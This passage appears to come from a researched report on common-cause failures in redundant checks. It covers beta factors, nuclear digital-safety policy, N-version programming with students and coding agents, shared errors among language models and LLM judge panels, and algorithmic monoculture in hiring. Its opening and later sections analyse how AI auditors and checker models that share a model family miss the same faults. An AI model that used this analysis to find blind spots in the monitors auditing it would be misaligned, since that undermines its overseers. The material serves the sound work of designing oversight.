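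Ghanem and Al-Bander also prove that, in this model, no number of auditors can catch the faults that a shared cause hides from all of them. With their assumed values, at least 9% of all faults go uncaught however many auditors there are if the auditors use the same model as the system they audit, and at least 4.6% if the models come from different vendors. A single auditor that shared no causes of failure with the system would miss only 1%, fewer than any number of auditors of either kind.

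The height of the floor is much less certain than its existence. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the 4.6% from Kohli's finding that nine AI models were worth about two independent votes, and they describe it as an upper limit. The same overlap between pairs could also arise if some faults were harder to catch than others but none was certain to escape every auditor. In that case nine auditors would all miss about 0.9% of faults, and adding more would keep reducing the figure. Telling these explanations apart requires testing at least three auditors together, because the overlap between pairs does not determine how often a larger group will all miss the same fault. The three reviewers above, for example, did better than their pairwise overlap suggested.

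### How do engineers choose β?

Engineers may estimate β using expert judgment, failure data or a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions. According to Rausand, they cover topics such as physical separation, differences in technology and maintenance staff, training, and the use of feedback from past failures. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β. This β is between 0.5% and 5% for the part of the system that makes the decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the equipment that carries out the decision.

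An operator could write a similar checklist for reviewers. It might ask whether they use different data, learned the rules from different people and decide before they see the system's answer. The questions would be useful, but the standard's table would not give a valid β for people or language models, because its scores are meant for safety equipment. The values in Ghanem and Al-Bander's study for auditors that share a model or vendor are far above anything the table can produce.

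The strongest objection to this approach is that β is hard to estimate for anything new. The nuclear industry has this problem with digital controls, even though its operators must report many kinds of failure. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, notes that data on common-cause failures in these systems are lacking and that analysts have had to assume a β. In one earlier study of a digital system that starts emergency cooling, the calculated chance that the system was unavailable depended almost entirely on the assumed β, rising from 1.7 in a million with β at 0.01 to 42 in a million with β at 0.2.

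Recent proposals also differ. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry body, suggests 0.05 for plants that follow its design method. Another research programme used about 0.17 and 0.21 for two types of processor in a reactor shutdown system.

Counting past failures may not be enough to estimate β. EPRI examined 49 events in safety-related digital systems at American plants between 1987 and 2006. In 27 of them, several redundant channels had the same defect, but none of these defects made a whole safety system fail. Dividing 27 by 49 would greatly overstate β, since a defect can be present in every channel without making them all fail. The lack of system failures is also limited evidence, because safety systems are seldom needed. One defect, in a self-testing feature that the designers had added, could have blocked the signal to start emergency cooling.

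Some engineers think no β can be right for software. A worn bearing fails at an unpredictable time, but a program with a bug fails every time the conditions that trigger it arise, and one program's bugs don't help predict another's. Risk analysts reply that nobody knows when those conditions will arise, so a probability can still reasonably express the uncertainty. Their argument is sound for deciding how much to spend across many systems, but it gives an operator little help with a particular program that has just gone into use.

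Reviewers are easier to test than reactor controls, because an operator can give two of them the same cases. But the test has to be large. With the 250 wrong decisions in the earlier example, the 8% overlap has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Even if the miss rate of 20% were known exactly, β could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5. At an error rate of 0.5%, the operator would have to judge about 50,000 cases correctly to find 250 wrong decisions. The operator could plant errors instead, but only the kinds that somebody had thought of.

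A rough estimate of β is sometimes enough. In the example with $20,000 errors, any β from 0.05 to 0.5 leads to the decision to hire two reviewers. The larger difficulty is that β, like the detection probability d, may be very different for a shared flaw than in an ordinary year's test. If the flaw comes from data that all the reviewers use, β may be close to 1.

### How regulators manage without a reliable β

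According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely a digital common-cause failure is, and testing can find every defect only in a few relatively simple systems. Two safety processors with identical software may therefore both fail, however reliable each appears. American nuclear policy avoids much of this difficulty by requiring applicants to assume that such a failure has occurred and work out what would happen to the plant.

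The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, which the commission approved in May 2023, sets out the current approach. An applicant must show that each failure it considers can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or would not add significantly to the plant's risk. If the applicant cannot, it must provide a "diverse means" of protection that the same failure is unlikely to disable. This can be an automatic system or an operator with enough time to act. It may do a different job from the system that failed, if the result is safe.

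The policy also requires controls and displays in the main control room that are independent of the digital system. Operators must be able to use them to start the most important safety functions by hand, such as cooling the core and sealing the containment building. An applicant can propose an alternative if the plant would be equally safe.

Since 2023, the NRC's policy has let applicants use risk calculations to justify less diversity. This was a reasonable concession, because a second system of a different design costs money, needs its own maintenance and can introduce faults of its own. The NRC expects a more thorough analysis for the system that shuts down the reactor than for a chiller that cools the control room. The backup need not meet the standards for safety-grade equipment if it is good enough for the job. It can be simple and somewhat less reliable than the main system, provided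 it is likely to work when the main system fails.

The details may change. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* describes a May 2025 presidential order to revise all the agency's regulations and guidance, with final versions due within 18 months.

A benefits office could use the same method without nuclear engineering expertise. It would assume that its program was misreading dates in every claim, then ask which of its checks would detect the error without relying on the program's dates. If none would, and the harm could be serious, it would add a check that would. It would also keep a way to pay claimants manually. A small staff could not make 2,740 decisions a day, but it might handle the few dozen that could not wait, as a reactor's manual controls cover only the most important functions.

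### Paying for a different kind of check

The model gives the dollar value of that difference. In the earlier example, where each error costs $20,000, each reviewer misses 20% of errors and β is 0.5, a second reviewer of the same kind prevents a loss of $9 per decision. A second check that misses just as many errors, but for entirely separate reasons, prevents a loss of $16. If a similar check costs $3, the operator should therefore be willing to pay up to $10 for the different one.

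A second check can be less accurate than the first reviewer and still be useful if it fails for different reasons. The first reviewer catches 80% of errors and misses 20%. Adding a similar reviewer reduces the missed errors by 9 percentage points, to 11%. A check with separate causes of failure achieves the same reduction if it catches only 45% of errors. An operator that compared the two options by accuracy alone would choose the less useful one in many cases.

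Ghanem and Al-Bander reach a similar result for AI auditors. They compare an outside firm that uses the same model family as the system it audits with an internal team that uses different models and a fixed-rule checker. Both have records that nobody can secretly alter. In the calculation, the outside firm exposes as few as 8.9% of missed faults, depending on the kind of fault, while the internal team exposes at least 51.6%. The internal team's figure falls to 30.6% under a less favorable assumption about the different models. An outside firm may still be more willing to report what it finds, which is a good reason to hire one, but it should use tools that don't rely on the audited system's model family.

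The case for a different check is even stronger when it is meant to detect a shared flaw. In the previous section, 4,560 random reviews a year cost $13,700 and revealed the running example's flaw in about five days, at $200 per error. Suppose one flaw in ten is invisible to anyone who sees only the file. Such a flaw would run all year and cost $20 million. With a 5% yearly chance of any flaw, invisible flaws would cost an average of $100,000 a year.

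Doubling the number of file reviews would cost another $13,700 and save about $6,000 by revealing the visible flaws sooner, but it would not help with the invisible ones. If the operator instead added about 320 of the previous section's $60 interviews a year, it would discover an invisible flaw after about ten weeks on average. The interviews would cost about $19,000 a year and reduce the average annual loss from invisible flaws to about $19,000, leaving the operator roughly $61,000 a year better off.

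These calculations assume that the operator can tell which checks have separate causes of failure, which is not always obvious from the outside. The NRC report describes a nuclear plant where relays in the emergency diesel generator controls were found, years after installation, to contain software. The relays had introduced a possible common-cause failure without the plant's staff knowing. An operator that buys a second check should ask the supplier which data, models and guidelines it uses, and treat anything the supplier will not disclose as shared.

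## Does a second model catch what the first one misses?

A second AI model can check a decision for much less than the $3 that a human review costs in the running example, so an operator may want to replace its reviewers with one. This works only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong. Software engineers have argued about the same question since the late 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, which is supposed to lead them to make different mistakes. A computer then runs all the versions and outputs the majority answer.

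### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

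Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the software blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so copying between classmates cannot explain them.

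About half of the faults affected two or more programs. For example, more than one student made the same mistake in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. They checked whether the angle at one of the points was 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be hard for everyone, or that testing might remove individual slips and leave common misconceptions behind. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect a shared specification causes shared mistakes, but that no known published study tests this.

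The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a second program would have exposed nearly all of the first one's failures, even though programs failed together more often than independence would predict. By the published counts, the average program failed on 702 inputs in a million. Two programs picked at random failed together on about 13 in a million, compared with fewer than one if their failures were independent. So when one program failed, a randomly chosen second program also failed only about 2% of the time. A single poor program accounts for half of all the failures, and without it the figure could be as high as 4%. Knight and Leveson wrote that N-version programming might still work, but less well than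 the theory of independent failures predicts.

### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never meet can still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. This is the difficulty of the input. It plays the same role as the year's error rate in the first section's random error rate model, so for two programs by programmers picked at random,

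P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two models failed independently, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input would be the square of the mean failure probability. The actual probability exceeds this by the variance of the failure probability across inputs. Failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely for any real task.

Suppose that 90% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the remaining 10% causes one program in ten to fail. The average failure rate is 1%, so if failures were independent, two programs chosen at random would both fail on one input in 10,000. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 1,000.

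The formula in the first section gives an error correlation of about 0.018 for Knight and Leveson's programs. Single failures were so rare that even this small correlation made the rate of double failures about 26 times the square of the mean failure rate.

In the model, majority voting increases errors on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 10% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails only 2.8% of the time. If 60% fail, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and a larger panel fails more often.

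Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A and θ_B, and

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Two programs written by different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because the covariance between the two methods' failure rates across cases can be negative. When both programs are written by the same method, that covariance is a variance, which can't be negative. Suppose half of all claims depend on a date and half on an income. Programs written by one method fail on 2% of the date claims and none of the income claims, and programs written by the other method do the reverse. Each program fails on 1% of claims overall, but the two never fail together, whereas independent programs would both fail on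 0.01% of claims. To get this benefit, the operator has to find two methods that have difficulty with different cases.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which Littlewood co-wrote, examines a trade-off in debugging several versions of a program. Each version becomes more reliable, but the versions may become less diverse, which can make it harder for one to catch what another misses.

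### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing a program several times used to be so expensive that mostly safety-critical industries were interested in N-version programming. AI coding agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the 200 tests. The last row of the table and the figure of 18 are calculated from the published counts.

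| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more would fail if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Tests on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Most programs to fail on one test | 8 | 18 |
| Chance that a random second program fails where the first did | 2% | 15% |

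A second agent's program was a worse check on the first than a second student's program had been, because when agents failed together, many more of them failed at once. The agents did fail together on fewer tests than the students. Comparing each group with chance is misleading because it makes the agents look less correlated than the students. The agents failed together about four times as often as expected by chance, and the students ten times.

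Nearly all of the overlap comes from one mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and 18 of the 48 calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle is often larger than necessary, and it is enormous when the points almost form a straight line. The mistake made these programs fail the same 419 tests, whichever agent wrote them and in whichever language. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This mistake seems to come from difficulty, since the programs used the wrong geometry, but some of the Gemini programs failed because the specification did not define how to compare two angles.

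Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Voting reduced failures, but almost all of the reduction came from faults that the programs did not share. One very bad program failed on 10,469 tests, and in any group of three the other two outvoted it. Voting only reduced failures from the circle mistake from an average of 157 per program to 131 per group, because in nearly a third of the groups at least two programs made that mistake.

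For an operator worried about shared flaws, the important number is the chance that the second program has the same flaw as the first. If the first has the circle mistake, that chance is 36%, because 17 of the other 47 programs have it too. If both programs have the mistake, they will probably agree on the wrong answer every time, and comparing them for another million tests won't reveal it. If only the first has it, they will disagree the first time the mistake matters.

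### Do models choose the same wrong answer?

A checking model can be useful even when it is wrong. If its wrong answer differs from the first model's, a person can look at the case because the two disagree. Cases in which both models give the same wrong answer are dangerous because there is no disagreement to flag them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, using published results from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figure was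 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. If the models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, comparing their answers would miss 30% of the first model's errors. If they matched only at the chance rate of about one in three, it would miss 17%.

More accurate models were more likely to share their errors. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy added about 5 points and a shared company about 7. Part of the accuracy effect may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two models that both answer a wrongly marked question correctly will appear to share an error. The models are from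 2025 or earlier, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

Two models from different suppliers may not really be different. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also used models to mark each other's answers. A model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. For an operator, this means that a checker as good as the system may share its errors, and a weaker one will raise more false alarms.

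### Two agents on the same task

Multiple-choice questions are unlike most office work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) reports tests of pairs of AI agents on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Fixed code scored the results, so no AI judge could add errors. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and passed its work to the second. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed only the second agent's model and ran 6,000 missions with each model. The last column of the table comes from their counts.

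| Second agent's model | Both failed, as a share of missions where either failed | Second succeeded, as a share of missions where the first failed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 90% | 8% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 74% | 3% |
| A model from a different company | 79% | 13% |

Two copies of one model nearly always failed on the same missions. Switching to a different model reduced the overlap. The smaller model was the worst of the three at completing missions that the first agent failed, succeeding on just 3% of them. It seems to do best on the first measure only because it also failed on 757 missions that the first agent completed.

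Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also used the odds ratio, a measure of association that doesn't depend in this way on how often each agent fails. By that measure, using a different model clearly helped, but choosing one from a different company had no consistent further effect.

These results probably exaggerate how badly a second model would do as a checker. The models were small, they failed more than a third of the missions, and nobody had asked the second agent to look for the first one's mistakes. The first agent's bad work could also have caused the second to fail. But that cannot fully explain why failures overlapped less between different models than between copies of one, because two smaller experiments found the same pattern when the agents did not see each other's work.

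A further test with a much stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, shows how misleading the headline measure can be. Grok failed 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed all 33. The second agent also failed 80 others, so both agents failed in only 29% of the missions where at least one did. A manager who saw that figure might mistake the second agent for an independent safeguard.

### Do more judges help?

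If two models share too many errors, an operator could add more models. Kohli found that nine models were worth about two independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) repeated the analysis on the same kinds of language task with 32 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. By the same measure, all 32 together were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes.

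Li and colleagues also considered questions on which people reasonably disagree. For each question, they compared the spread of the panel's answers with that of 100 people's answers. By this standard, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 people picked at random. They estimate that adding similar models without limit would raise this only to between 2.4 and 4.0 people.

Choosing the members more carefully helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models on each of four datasets, eight panels in all, and tried replacing one or two models in each. For every panel, they found a swap that raised its effective size by 25% to 56% and the accuracy of its majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best models' votes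 had been mostly redundant, so the panel lost little when one was removed.

Operators will probably see smaller gains in practice, because Li and colleagues chose the panels and scored them on the same items. Effective size also measures how varied the models' errors are, so a 50% increase does not mean 50% more independent votes. Still, choosing the top models on a leaderboard looks like a poor way to assemble a panel.

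### How much agreement is too much?

Several of these studies compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the result depends heavily on how one defines chance. Garg also co-wrote the leaderboard study, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier work.

The simplest baseline for how often two models should both be wrong uses only their accuracy and assumes their errors are independent. If each model answers 80% of questions correctly, the expected rate is 4%. But suppose a fifth of the questions are so hard that both models fail them all, and the rest are so easy that both answer them correctly. Both models will then be wrong on 20% of the questions. A baseline that accounts for difficulty would also be 20%, so the models show no excess agreement.

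When Jo and colleagues applied such a baseline to Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they warn against concluding that the models are independent. The analysis estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the analysis counts the questions in it as hard and doesn't detect the blind spot.

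They demonstrated this with 40 random forests, models that each combine many decision trees, trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Analysed on their own, the forests seemed almost uncorrelated. Their correlations appeared only when Jo and colleagues added other types of model to the comparison. The same happened with OpenAI's models on HELM. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the HELM models as a group are independent or so alike that the analysis cannot detect their correlation. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same developers and families clustered together, and question types could not explain the clustering, which suggests that these models share some errors.

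Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any agreement. They recommend choosing the baseline for theoretical reasons, comparing a diverse set of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

The forecasting results in Spiro (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, need similar care. Spiro reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions, and cites earlier research that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The models were of GPT-4o's generation. The measure also overstates how much the models have in common, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always gave forecasts near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular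 mistake.

The dispute about baselines matters less to an operator than to a researcher. As Knight and Leveson pointed out, it makes no operational difference why two programs fail on the same input. If both models miss an error, nobody corrects it, whether or not the overlap is statistically excessive. The cause matters when the operator chooses a remedy. A human reviewer may fail too if the case is hard for everyone, but a tendency that only the models share is a good reason to use one. On the language tasks Kohli studied, difficulty for people explained only a small part of the models' overlap, which favours human review, at least for tasks like those.

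### What is a second model worth?

Suppose the operator in the running example pays one cent per decision for another model. The second model disagrees with half of the system's wrong decisions and 1% of its right ones. These numbers are invented to show how the costs compare.

In an ordinary year, the second model flags 2,500 errors and about 10,000 correct decisions. Human reviewers check all of them for about $37,000 and correct 2,000 errors, which prevents $400,000 of losses. After paying $10,000 for the model, the operator is about $350,000 better off. One flagged case in five is wrong, so reviewing a flagged case saves about $32, compared with $0.80 for a random case.

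Even a weak second model can save more than it costs when used as a filter. If it flagged only 8% of the errors, the operator would still gain about $23,000. False alarms matter more than a low detection rate. If the model also flagged 5% of the correct decisions, it would have to flag about 20% of the errors to break even.

The second model cannot simply replace the reviewers, because somebody has to decide which model is right when the two disagree. By the same numbers, letting the second model overrule the first would correct at most 2,500 errors and create about 10,000 new ones. A third model could break the tie, but the voting experiment suggests that this would do little to correct a mistake that many models make.

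When the first model has a flaw that the second lacks, disagreements between them rise from about 34 a day to about 300, and the operator should notice within a day or two. If both models have the flaw, they agree, and it can go unnoticed all year. Suppose the second model shares 36% of the first model's flaws, as with the circle mistake. If a flaw costs $20 million and has a 5% chance of occurring each year, the flaws that both models share would cost an average of $360,000 a year.

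Random-sample review would find most of those flaws at far lower cost. The square-root rule gives 4,560 reviews a year with no second model, about 2,700 with one that immediately exposes 64% of flaws, and about 4,300 with one that shares 90% of the first model's flaws. A second model therefore somewhat reduces the need for random review but does not come close to eliminating it. The sample also has to include cases on which the two models agree, because that is where a shared flaw would be.

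### Which differences matter?

Using different programming languages did little to reduce shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment. When two programs in different languages each failed at least one test, they failed exactly the same tests more than half the time. Changing the company had a small or inconsistent effect in the other studies. Changing the model helps more, and an operator should at least avoid checking a model with a copy of itself. Presenting the question differently is a weak substitute for changing the model. When Li and colleagues reordered the answer options, some judges changed their answers, but the answers remained much more alike than if they had changed independently.

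Dung and Mai (2025) conclude in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should often prefer a less reliable AI safety technique if it fails in different conditions from the others. This matches the result of the beta-factor calculation. Li and colleagues' swaps are a practical example.

An operator can test for useful differences by giving several candidate models the same set of cases, including a few hundred that the current system got wrong. The operator can then compare the share of those errors that each candidate flags, along with its false alarms. The total overlap in failures is a poor substitute for this comparison, as the Grok result shows. As with tests of human reviewers, the results may not hold for a new kind of flaw.

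In all of these experiments, every program or model had essentially the same task and information. The results therefore show what an operator gains by using a different checker, but almost nothing about the gain from giving the checker different information. Different information probably helps more when the flaw is in the data, as HMRC's payroll check showed.

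## What changes when many organisations use the same model?

An operator can avoid using copies of one model to check each other, but it cannot control which models other organisations use. If most lenders or employers buy the same model, its flaws affect people at most places they apply. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

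The most obvious danger of sharing a model is that every organisation using it can suddenly fail at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes how a shared algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions, even when it is working normally and is more accurate than any alternative available to the firms.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

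In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or buy a ranking from a vendor, which sells the same ranking to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. With invented numbers, the rankings place the outstanding candidate as follows.

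| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own staff | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The vendor's algorithm | 55% | 26% | 19% |

The algorithm is better than the staff because it ranks the outstanding candidate first more often and last less often. If both firms use it, they hire its top two candidates, so they miss the outstanding candidate only when it ranks that person last. One of them hires the outstanding candidate 81% of the time.

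If both firms rely on their own, less accurate staff, the firm that goes first hires the outstanding candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm uses its own list, drawn up independently. It hires the outstanding candidate if its list ranks them first, or second behind the person just hired, which has a probability of 50% + 15%, or 65%. The chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%.

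Neither firm has a reason to go back to its own staff, however. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 44.5% | 40.5% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. A good enough algorithm removes the problem. In this example, it would have to rank the outstanding candidate in the top two more than 82.5% of the time.

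Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that will create this trap if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second, and a firm that hires after its rival must do better if the rival used a less accurate ranking. Several standard models of ranking meet these conditions, but others don't. In one that doesn't, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In a simulation with 15 candidates, a firm did better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy.

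The loss may also be small. In one of their examples, the hires are worth about 4% less when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when every firm makes the choice that is best for itself, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided no hire has negative value.

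This result rules out a collapse, but it doesn't show that monoculture is harmless, because a loss of half would still be enormous. The result also assumes that the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far advice can violate this condition, there is no limit on the loss either. A shared flaw might cause a violation for the people it affects, for example if the advice ranks well-qualified applicants with foreign degrees below unqualified ones.

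### Rejected everywhere

A system's average quality may not show how it affects individuals. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Picking on the Same Person* that when organisations share systems, the same people could repeatedly get bad outcomes. In the extreme case, called systemic exclusion, every organisation a person applies to rejects them.

Kim and colleagues, whose leaderboard study measured how often models share wrong answers, also simulated a job market. They had 20 language models score real résumés against job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Applying to 20 of these firms gave people about the same chance of getting an interview as applying to five or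 six firms that chose independently.

Not all of that 20% is error. If all 20 firms judged the applicants perfectly, they would interview the same 25% and exclude the other 75%. The simulation shows how much the models agree, but a high exclusion rate doesn't prove that they are rejecting good applicants.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real decisions. The study covered 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations from the software. It turned down about 42% of applications on average. At that rate, if the decisions were independent, only about one in 6,000 of these people would be turned down for all ten positions. This comparison is rough because some positions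 are harder to get than others, but the 4% is also higher than a baseline that accounts for this.

Most of these applicants faced a different model for each position. However, pymetrics stored their game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a second application in that period relied on the same results as the first.

The researchers also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people apply for only some jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

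For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections were consistent with independent decisions. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that shared software causes repeated rejections, because the experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. Jo and colleagues raised the same problem about comparisons of language models, where independent models may fail on the same hard questions. The pymetrics study did not test whether the scores predict job performance, so it cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

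### Can applicants gain from a shared model?

If a firm's preferred applicants take jobs elsewhere, it makes offers to others to fill its places. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) accounts for this by modelling a market with a fixed number of places, all of which the firms want to fill. In such a market, sharing a model can change which people miss out but not how many.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 places at 25 firms. If the firms share a model, the same 500 people get offers from all of them and can choose their favourite. If the firms evaluate people separately, they make offers to more people, and many successful applicants have to settle for a firm they like less. Applicants are therefore better off on average with the shared model. In the simplest version of Peng and Garg's mathematical model, everyone who gets a place when firms share a model gets their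 first choice.

Strong applicants lose out when the shared model underrates them. If firms evaluated applicants separately, at least one would probably recognise their ability, but a shared model gives them only one chance. For the same reason, sending more applications helps less, which is fairer to people who can send only a few. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to get a job when the firms' preferences were random, but only about twice as likely when the firms all used the same language model.

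Peng and Garg's result requires a fixed number of places, employers who want the same qualities, and applicants who differ in which firms they prefer. Their proofs also leave out the possibility that a shared model spreads a bias against a particular group.

The first condition is reasonable for university places and many jobs, but less so for loans and benefits. When a lender that approves everyone above a certain score wrongly refuses a good borrower, it doesn't lend to someone else instead. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the exclusion objection fails for hiring. They accept that separate algorithms would give more people a job if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but reply that this assumes separate algorithms create more jobs. That is a good reply about jobs, but separate algorithms could lead to more loans.

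Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared algorithm can combine many estimates. In their simulations, firms that shared the average of many separate estimates hired the best people, and firms that each used their own estimate came a close second. Firms that shared a single estimate did worst. However, somebody still has to pay to collect the different information that makes the separate estimates useful.

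### Training models that fail on different people

A vendor could instead give its customers different models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a vendor can use one dataset to train several accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same person.

The simplest method is to divide the data and train each model on a separate part. If each model has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular applicant, three models trained on independent data will all misjudge that applicant only 0.1% of the time. Each part must be large enough to train an accurate model, so a vendor with limited data has to accept less accurate models in return for fewer applicants whom every model misjudges.

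The other method is to train several models on the same data with different random choices, such as different starting values. This works only if those choices caused the error. Cohen and colleagues prove that it works for most training datasets if the training procedure is "replicable", meaning that the same random choices usually lead to the same predictions even when the model is trained on new data. If the data hardly affect the prediction, most of the variation must come from the random choices, and a vendor can easily make new ones. Replicable training needs far more data, however, so a vendor that wants only a few models can usually get them with less data by dividing the data between them.

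Neither method helps people whom the data leave out. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career path. A random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody like that, and every model trained on it may then reject such people. With 5,000 in the sample, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper's results apply to idealised learning problems. It leaves for future work models built on the same pretrained system, which is how many companies now build their products.

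### What a shared model does to ordinary checks

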